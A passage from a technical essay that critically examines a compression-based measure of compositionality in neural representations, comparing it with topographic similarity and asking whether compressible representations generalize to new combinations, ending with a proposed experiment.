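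This conclusion is weak because the experiment made the languages similar from the start. All the captions are translations of the same English sentences, and machine translation can carry over features of the original. The developers of the multilingual model also trained it to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. That makes an equal K(Z) plausible, but it also makes the four tables of vectors nearly copies of one another. Any remaining differences could come from the quality of the translations or from how much text in each language the models were trained on. Elmoznino and colleagues list both as limitations, and add that such vectors are unlikely to capture everything a sentence means to a person.

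Topographic similarity was close to 0 for the three European languages and −0.2 for Japanese. These values are hard to believe as measures of compositionality, probably because edit distance is suited to short codes in which every position has a fixed role. Bailey and colleagues give the example of "My dog is large" and "He is big, my hound", which mean nearly the same but share few words in the same order. Conversely, adding "not" changes a sentence's meaning a great deal but its wording very little. *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022) similarly calls the measure too rigid because it ignores argument structure, context and the forms of words. Japanese text also has no spaces between words, so its score may depend on how the program divided the sentences.

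The caption experiment doesn't show that the two measures disagree about languages, because one was used outside the range where it works and the other had little to distinguish.

### Rules that distances miss

The two measures must agree when each word changes its own part of the representation and every word substitution changes the representation by a similar amount. Distances between sentences are then similar to distances between their representations, and f needs only one vector per word. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that topographic similarity is a reasonable shortcut because simple functions tend to preserve the structure of their inputs.

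But some simple functions don't preserve distances. In language B from the previous section, the first word gives the colour, and the shape depends on the second word minus the first, modulo 8. The table compares B with language A, in which each word gives one attribute, and with an arbitrary language. The ratio assumes an idealized learner biased towards the right kind of rule.

| Language for 64 objects | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Cᴸ(Z) |
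|---|---|---|---|
| A: one attribute per word | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| B: shape from the difference of two words | 0.36 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Arbitrary | about 0 | about 0 | 1 |

Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) tested such cases systematically in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*. They call a language trivially compositional if the meaning of a phrase is just the overlap of the meanings of its words, as in "blue circle". "Good cook" is not trivial, because a good cook need not be a good person. They wrote nine artificial languages for objects with a shape and a colour. One was trivially compositional, six followed more complicated rules, and two had no rule.

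One of the six languages had a word for "box" and a negation sign, and its expression for a circle was "not box". In another, the same symbol meant a colour in the first position and a shape in the second. In the "entangled" language, one symbol encoded the difference between colour and shape, and the other their sum, modulo the number of values.

The researchers scored all nine languages with seven metrics. Nearly all the metrics gave high scores to the trivial language and low scores to the two without a rule, but most also gave low scores to the languages with complicated rules. Topographic similarity and positional disentanglement detected compositionality only in the simplest of these, such as negation and sensitivity to word order. For the entangled language with 25 colours and 25 shapes, one can calculate a topographic similarity of −0.08 and a positional disentanglement of 0, which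 are close to the scores of a random code.

Tree reconstruction error, Andreas's measure, was the only metric that recognized all six, which it did when the rule for combining two vectors was a learned linear function. When Korbak and colleagues used a neural network with 50 hidden units instead, even the languages without a rule could be reconstructed well, while the one whose message length depended on context got a bad score. The result therefore depended on choosing a class of functions that was neither too weak nor too strong.

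A definition that counts bits wouldn't need that choice, at least in principle. Listing all 625 objects takes about 5,800 bits. A program that reproduces them from the sentences of the entangled language needs at most 167 bits for the meanings of the symbols, plus a short instruction for the arithmetic. A language without a rule would save almost no bits. So Elmoznino and colleagues' ratio should separate all six rule-based languages from the other two, which is a better argument for it than any of the sweeps.

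The advantage could disappear in practice. Korbak and colleagues also trained neural networks to interpret the languages, and the networks did poorly on new objects in five of the six languages with complicated rules. A prequential code from a similar network would probably be long for those five languages. Measuring these code lengths for the nine languages would be easy, but nobody seems to have published the results.

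Topographic similarity can also be high when the description is long. Suppose the layer that adds object and background vectors also gives each of the 10,000 scenes its own random deviation, a tenth the size of a typical part vector. The distances between scenes hardly change. But with part vectors of typical size 1 and a precision of 0.01, the deviations take about 27 million bits to describe, compared with 0.9 million for the part vectors. Whether this layer is compositional depends on whether the network uses the small deviations, and we can't determine this from either measure.

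### What agreement with intuition can establish

Elmoznino and colleagues argue that a formal definition of compositionality should agree with our intuitions, generalize them in meaningful ways and be quantitatively consistent. Agreement with intuition is a useful minimum requirement. It rules out the standard definition, which accepts a list of unrelated meanings. It also rules out tree reconstruction error as a complete definition, because a constant representation gets a perfect score.

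Beyond that, the synthetic sweeps are weak evidence. The authors chose both the formula and the properties to vary, and those choices mathematically determined how C(Z) would change. The sweeps also don't single out that formula. The approximation M log₂|V| / (2.02 D) has no term for the semantics function, but it follows C(Z) closely in three of the four lookup-table sweeps.

Sweeping the number of rows or the precision would have had a different outcome. C(Z), the measure that Elmoznino and colleagues propose, also depends on both, although neither affects how reusable the parts are. Topographic similarity would barely change. C(Z) would therefore fail by the standard they apply to topographic similarity.

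Newer work hasn't settled which measure is better. *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) criticizes existing scores as coarse and opaque. It instead finds the best match between the words of an emergent language and human concepts, so readers can see which words fit. The same objection applies to C(Z) unless its author also publishes the sentences. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2025), which shares two authors with the work on the ratio, finds that a dataset's compositionality is reflected in the number of dimensions a language model's representations occupy. This fits the idea that compositional data have a simple description, but it doesn't test the ratio.

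Agreement between C(Z) and topographic similarity would be stronger evidence if both were estimated without knowing the generator, on many languages that differ in more than one way. Even then, it would mainly confirm that both measures reward a separate and similar contribution from each word. To show the value of counting bits, the paper would need languages with a short rule that doesn't preserve distances, where the two measures should disagree.

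## Does a compressible representation generalize to new combinations?

The main reason to care about compositionality is compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A score that agrees with intuition is of little use unless it also helps predict how a network behaves. In an appendix, Elmoznino and colleagues hypothesize that representations with a higher C(Z) allow better compositional generalization, and they call testing this one of their central goals for future work. They don't attempt a proof, which they expect to be difficult because the definition is so general.

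Their argument has three steps:

1. A high C(Z) means that a simple function f maps sentences to vectors, and a simple function that fits the known sentences should extend to new ones.
2. New combinations of parts therefore get meaningful vectors instead of arbitrary ones.
3. The later layers of the network can use these vectors to respond correctly.

The argument assumes that f is simple, but a high C(Z) doesn't guarantee this. In the default synthetic data, doubling the noise lowers C(Z) from 1.41 to 1.27 but barely affects generalization, because every word remains easy to read off the row. With a million rows, replacing the table of single words with a table of four-word chunks lowers C(Z) only from 1.410 to 1.406, but generalization becomes much worse because the new table fails on every chunk missing from the training data.

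### When a simple rule extends to new sentences

Suppose that f really is simple and adds an object vector to a background vector. Three scenes are then enough to predict a fourth:

z(cow, beach) = z(cow, field) − z(umbrella, field) + z(umbrella, beach)

A function could also add the vectors for every scene except a cow on a beach, where it returns zeros. It fits the same three scenes, but naming the exception among 10,000 scenes takes about 13 bits, plus the code that handles it. The shortest program therefore leaves the exception out. This is the best argument for the hypothesis, since a preference for short descriptions rules out arbitrary behaviour where there are no data.

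The prediction depends on which combinations the data contain. We can draw a dot for each object and each background, and a line between each pair that occurs together. The data determine the sum for a new pair if a path of lines connects its two dots. With 100 objects and 100 backgrounds, 199 well-chosen pairs are enough to connect everything, and a random 1,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs do so more than 99% of the time.

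If farm objects occur only with farm backgrounds and seaside objects only with seaside backgrounds, no chain of known scenes connects the cow to the beach. We could add any vector to all the farm objects and subtract it from all the farm backgrounds. This would leave the known scenes the same but change the prediction for a cow on a beach. Compression gives little reason to prefer one of these descriptions to another.

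This problem may not affect C(Z). Without noise, the layer that adds object and background vectors scores 1.08 on 10,000 pictures in which every pairing can occur. If each object instead appears only against its own background, one word describes both, so the sentences and the stored vectors each take half as many bits, and the score is still 1.08. But the description no longer separates objects from backgrounds, so it can't be used to predict any new combination.

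Marty and colleagues discuss a related danger for classifiers, using photographs in which water birds appear mostly on water and land birds mostly on land. The background is simpler to recognize than the bird, so a learner that prefers short descriptions may rely on it and misclassify a water bird on land. More data can rule out this shortcut, but still more can make complex, unreliable cues worth learning. The learner therefore favours the reliable feature, the bird itself, only above a minimum dataset size and sometimes only below a maximum. More varied training environments reduce the minimum because they make the shortcut less accurate. A preference for simplicity can thus help or hurt with new combinations, depending on the amount and variety of the data.

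### What ordinary generalization bounds cover

Learning theory does connect short descriptions to success on new data. A rule that gives the wrong answer in a share ε of cases passes N random tests with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, and there are few short rules that could pass by luck. With 95% confidence, any rule of L bits that makes no errors on N random examples therefore has an error rate of at most

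(0.69 L + 3) / N

on new examples from the same source. For a rule of 2,000 bits and 100,000 examples, this is 1.4%.

The guarantee covers only examples from the same source as the training examples. If that source never produces a cow on a beach, the rule can be wrong about every such picture without affecting its error rate. Even if all 10,000 scenes are equally likely, an error rate of 1.4% allows the rule to fail completely on 139 of them.

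The October 2026 results on prequential regret, the part of the code length that represents the learned model, have a similar limitation. The bounds in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* assume that a single pool of examples is split at random into training and test sets. If the pool contains each sentence only once, a random split holds out new combinations, so the bounds are relevant to combinations missing at random from the training data. They don't cover combinations left out deliberately or in a pattern.

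For example, there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight test sentences from the language of 64 two-word sentences. A guarantee that holds for 95% of these choices can fail for the other 220 million, which may include the few that test a systematic gap. If the pool contains many pictures of each combination, a random test set will contain new pictures of familiar combinations, so it won't measure generalization to new combinations.

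### The rule is not the network

Even if f extends correctly to new combinations, the network may not, because f is part of our description of the table Z and not part of the network. When the network receives its first picture of a cow on a beach, it computes the vector with its own weights, without using f.

A network can have a compressible representation and still fail to generalize to new combinations. For example, it could have one hidden unit for each familiar combination, with outgoing weights equal to the sum of an object vector and a background vector. On familiar pictures, it produces the same representations as a network that adds the vectors, so C(Z) is the same for both. But a new combination activates none of the units, so the network outputs a vector of zeros. Ordinary training may rarely produce such a network, but that is a claim about training that C(Z) can't establish.

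Ren avoids this gap by stating the requirement for all combinations. In his framework, relevant factors G (such as object and background) and irrelevant factors O determine each input, while the label depends only on G and possibly noise. The rules that produce inputs and labels stay the same between training and testing, but in the hardest case no combination of relevant factors occurs in both. Ren hypothesizes that generalization then requires the representation to contain exactly the information in G and preserve G's structure.

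Unlike a high C(Z), this applies to inputs the network hasn't seen and excludes irrelevant information. In noisy data, C(Z) tends to rise with every additional independent word, whether or not the task depends on it. A layer that encodes the lighting and camera angle of each picture in reusable parts can score higher than one that encodes only the object and the background.

The argument is stronger for a generative model that Elmoznino and colleagues also propose. The model draws a new sentence from the prior p_w and passes it through f to obtain a vector, which a network could then use for visual reasoning. Because f itself produces the vector here, a rule that extends to new sentences gives new combinations the intended vectors.

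### What later layers can do with the vectors

A good vector for a new combination helps only if the rest of the network responds to it correctly. Theories that guarantee this make assumptions about the later layers as well as the representation. According to Elmoznino and colleagues, Wiedemer and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the representation is perfectly disentangled with respect to the task's parts. A second paper by Wiedemer and colleagues, from 2024, gives each object its own slot in the representation and requires the model that reads the slots to be additive. Lachapelle and colleagues also require additivity, but for disentangled factors. C(Z) makes no such assumptions, so it applies to more representations but doesn't guarantee that the network will handle new combinations correctly.

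Lippl and Stachenfeld studied kernel models, which predict an output from an input's similarity to the training examples. If similarity depends only on which parts two inputs share, the prediction is a sum of one value for each part of the input and one for each combination of its parts that appeared in the training data. They call this property conjunction-wise additivity. If the training data has no cow on a beach, that pair has no value of its own, so the prediction is the value for "cow" plus the value for "beach".

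This rules out some tasks. Suppose the model has to say whether an object belongs where it is. The answer is 1 for a cow in a field or an umbrella on a beach, and 0 for a cow on a beach or an umbrella in a field. If each answer is the sum of a value for the object and a value for the place, the two correct pairings must have the same total as the two incorrect ones, because both totals contain the same four values. But the totals should be 2 and 0, so no such sum can give the right answers, however compositional the representation is.

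Such a model can partly fail even on a task that suits it. Suppose an input has two parts with eight possible values each, and the output is the sum of one number for each part, where the numbers for each part average zero. We train on 56 of the 64 combinations, leaving out eight pairs that together include each value exactly once. Suppose also that two combinations gain one point of similarity for each part they share, and another if they are the same pair. The model that fits the training data with the smallest weights then predicts 86% of the correct output for the eight new pairs, because it attributes some of each training output to the specific pair rather than to its parts. If being the same pair adds ten points instead, the figure falls to 38%. The representation and its C(Z) are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the later layers use the representation.

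Experiments with neural networks also show that a factored representation isn't enough for generalizing to new combinations. When Liang and colleagues trained networks to draw a bright spot from separate x and y coordinates, standard architectures failed to draw it correctly in the region left out of training, because later layers mixed the coordinates together.

### Complexity as sensitivity to each part

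In *What Makes Models Compositional?*, Ram, Klinger and Gray (2024) analyse the network's computation rather than its activations. They write a function of a sequence X = (x₁, ..., x_L) as

f(X) = h( g^D(X) ( e(x₁), ..., e(x_L) ) )

Here e turns each token into a vector, g combines several vectors into one, and h turns the final vectors into an output. D(X) is a diagram showing which vectors g combines and in what order, and g^D(X) applies g repeatedly according to this diagram.

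Their measure of complexity is the influence of each token on the output. If g can magnify a change in one of its inputs by at most a factor c, the influence of token i is

δᵢ = Σ c^(length of path)

summed over all paths from the token to the output. With 16 tokens and c = 2, the largest influence is 32,768 for a recurrent network, which reads the tokens one after another, and 16 for a balanced tree that joins neighbouring pairs. Ram and colleagues argue that a small influence leaves more structure to carry over when one token replaces another, which is exactly what happens in a new combination.

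This measure doesn't always increase with description length. A recurrent network reuses one function g at every step, so f can have a short description even though the first token has an enormous influence. A lookup table in h may make the description of f very long, but it doesn't increase the influence at all, because the paths end before h.

One theorem by Ram and colleagues compares functions whose diagram depends on the input with fixed models, which use the same diagram for every input of a given length. In the worst case, the error of the best fixed model is at least proportional to the largest influence δ. When a grammar builds the representation, the order of combination depends on the sentence, and later layers with fixed connections may be unable to follow that order even if f is simple. Ram and colleagues count a standard transformer as fixed because every position attends to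 every other, but they don't count a transformer whose attention selects a few positions according to the input.

They also report that Jarvis and colleagues had found that modular functions can generalize systematically on data with compositional structure, while functions without modules do not. The modular functions also failed when their modules didn't match the data's structure.

### Why networks learn compositional mappings sooner

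The hypothesis is more plausible if training itself favours rules that extend to new combinations. Ren and Danica Sutherland explain why it might by analysing how training on one example affects predictions for others. After a small gradient step on one example, the change in the network's prediction for another depends mainly on how similar the two examples are to the network and how large its error was on the first. If the examples require compatible changes, each step also improves the other predictions, but if the changes conflict, the steps partly cancel out.

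For example, a network with no hidden units might learn to predict an object's colour from the two words in each of the 64 sentences, starting with the same probability for all eight colours. In a compositional language, the eight sentences with the same first word all have the same colour, so their effects on that word's weights add up. The effects on the second word's weights cancel out, because each second word occurs once with every colour. In an arbitrary language, each sentence has seven others with the same first word, but on average fewer than one of them (0.8) has the same colour. The first training step on all 64 sentences moves the prediction towards the correct colour about 4.5 times as far in the compositional language as in the arbitrary one.

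Ren reports that networks learned simpler mappings faster on an artificial dataset with four groups of mappings. He also found that iterated learning improved compositional generalization on several tasks and types of data. He attributes the improvement to repeated selection for mappings that are easy to learn.

These results support a link between simplicity and generalization, but they don't isolate C(Z) as the cause. Compatible training examples could make a network learn quickly, give it a compressible representation and help it generalize. Ren also warns that optimizing learning speed directly is risky, because a measure tends to stop being informative once it becomes a target.

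### Evidence from emergent languages

The most direct older tests come from languages that networks invent, and their results were discouraging. In 2020, *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* tested whether networks could communicate about combinations of attributes they had not seen in training. They learned to do so when the set of possible inputs was large enough, but their success did not correlate with how compositional their languages were. New networks did, however, learn more compositional languages more easily. The same year, Kharitonov and Baroni argued that, depending on the task, non-compositional languages can generalize as well as compositional ones, or better.

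These findings are evidence against the general idea that compositionality is necessary for generalization. They are weaker evidence against C(Z), because measures such as topographic similarity give low scores to languages with short but unusual rules. A language could therefore score low on these measures and still have a simple f.

The artificial languages of Korbak and colleagues are a harder test for the hypothesis. Six of them have complicated but short rules, so all six should have high scores, but networks did poorly on new objects in five of them. Evidently, a short program for the mapping didn't help when the network couldn't find it.

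Estimating the scores by prequential coding with the same kind of network would make the hypothesis fit these results better, but partly because of how the scores are calculated. If no sentence repeats, every sentence the network has to predict is a new combination, so the score already measures a form of the generalization it is supposed to predict.

### Evidence from trained classifiers

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* comes closest to a large comparison between compression and generalization in ordinary networks. The table shows how several measures correlate with the difference between test and training loss for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The first three rows come from earlier work with matching settings.

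| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the input in the layers, average | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Information about the input in the layers, minimum | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Information about the training set in the weights | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.88 |

All of these tests used new photographs from the same ten classes, so they don't measure generalization to new combinations. The first two rows also use a different sense of compression, in which a representation is compressed if it retains little information about its input. Networks that retained less tended to have a smaller gap. C(Z) is instead high when a representation contains a lot of information and most of it can be encoded in the sentences, so a representation that discards nearly everything would be highly compressed in the first sense but have a low C(Z).

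Elmoznino and colleagues point out that ordinary training produces surprisingly simple representations that generalize well to similar data but not to new combinations. If so, simplicity alone isn't enough. They suggest that the simplest representation for one task may have no reusable parts, just as a programmer gains nothing from writing a library for a single short program. Training on many related tasks could make reusable parts worthwhile. They cite several studies in which such training led to disentangled representations, but none measured C(Z).

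The order of training data may matter too. Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether curricula that score highly on their measure of novel structure lead to more reusable representations. They connect this to Kumar and colleagues (2025), who found that networks evolved through open-ended search, with people choosing what to keep, had more unified and factored representations than networks trained only to reproduce the final result.

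### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

Elmoznino and colleagues plan to measure C(Z) for many models and correlate it with compositional generalization. Nobody has a reliable way to find the sentences for a real layer, so it would make sense to start with pictures whose factors are known and use Cᴸ(Z), the version of the score that takes the sentences as given.

The pictures could show ten shapes in ten colours on ten backgrounds, which makes 1,000 combinations. If the shapes and colours are each numbered from 0 to 9, removing every picture whose shape and colour have the same number takes out 100 combinations but leaves each shape with nine colours and each colour with nine shapes. The remaining pairs connect all the shapes and colours, so an additive rule would determine the missing pairs.

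Researchers would then train perhaps 100 networks that differ in architecture, regularization and number of tasks, and calculate each network's score from familiar combinations only. The learner that estimates the score should differ from the networks under test. They should use the same pictures and precision for every network, and report the bits for f and for the errors separately.

Three measurements on the missing combinations would test the three steps:

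- The number of bits needed to correct the predictions of f for the new vectors would show whether the rule extends to the network's actual behaviour.
- The accuracy of a new, simple output layer, trained only on familiar combinations, would show whether the new vectors are usable.
- The accuracy of the original network would show whether its own later layers use them.

Each should be compared with accuracy on new pictures of familiar combinations, because a generally better network may do well on everything. The score should also predict more than topographic similarity or a simple test of whether the vectors are sums of parts. With 100 networks, an observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.47, which excludes zero but is too wide to estimate the strength of the relationship precisely.

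A correlation could still reflect a common cause, so the researchers should also try to change the score directly. They could train pairs of networks on the same data, penalizing long descriptions in only one network of each pair, and then compare the two networks in each pair that perform equally well on familiar combinations. If the penalty raises the score without improving accuracy on the missing combinations, that would count against the hypothesis, even if the 100 original networks showed a strong correlation.
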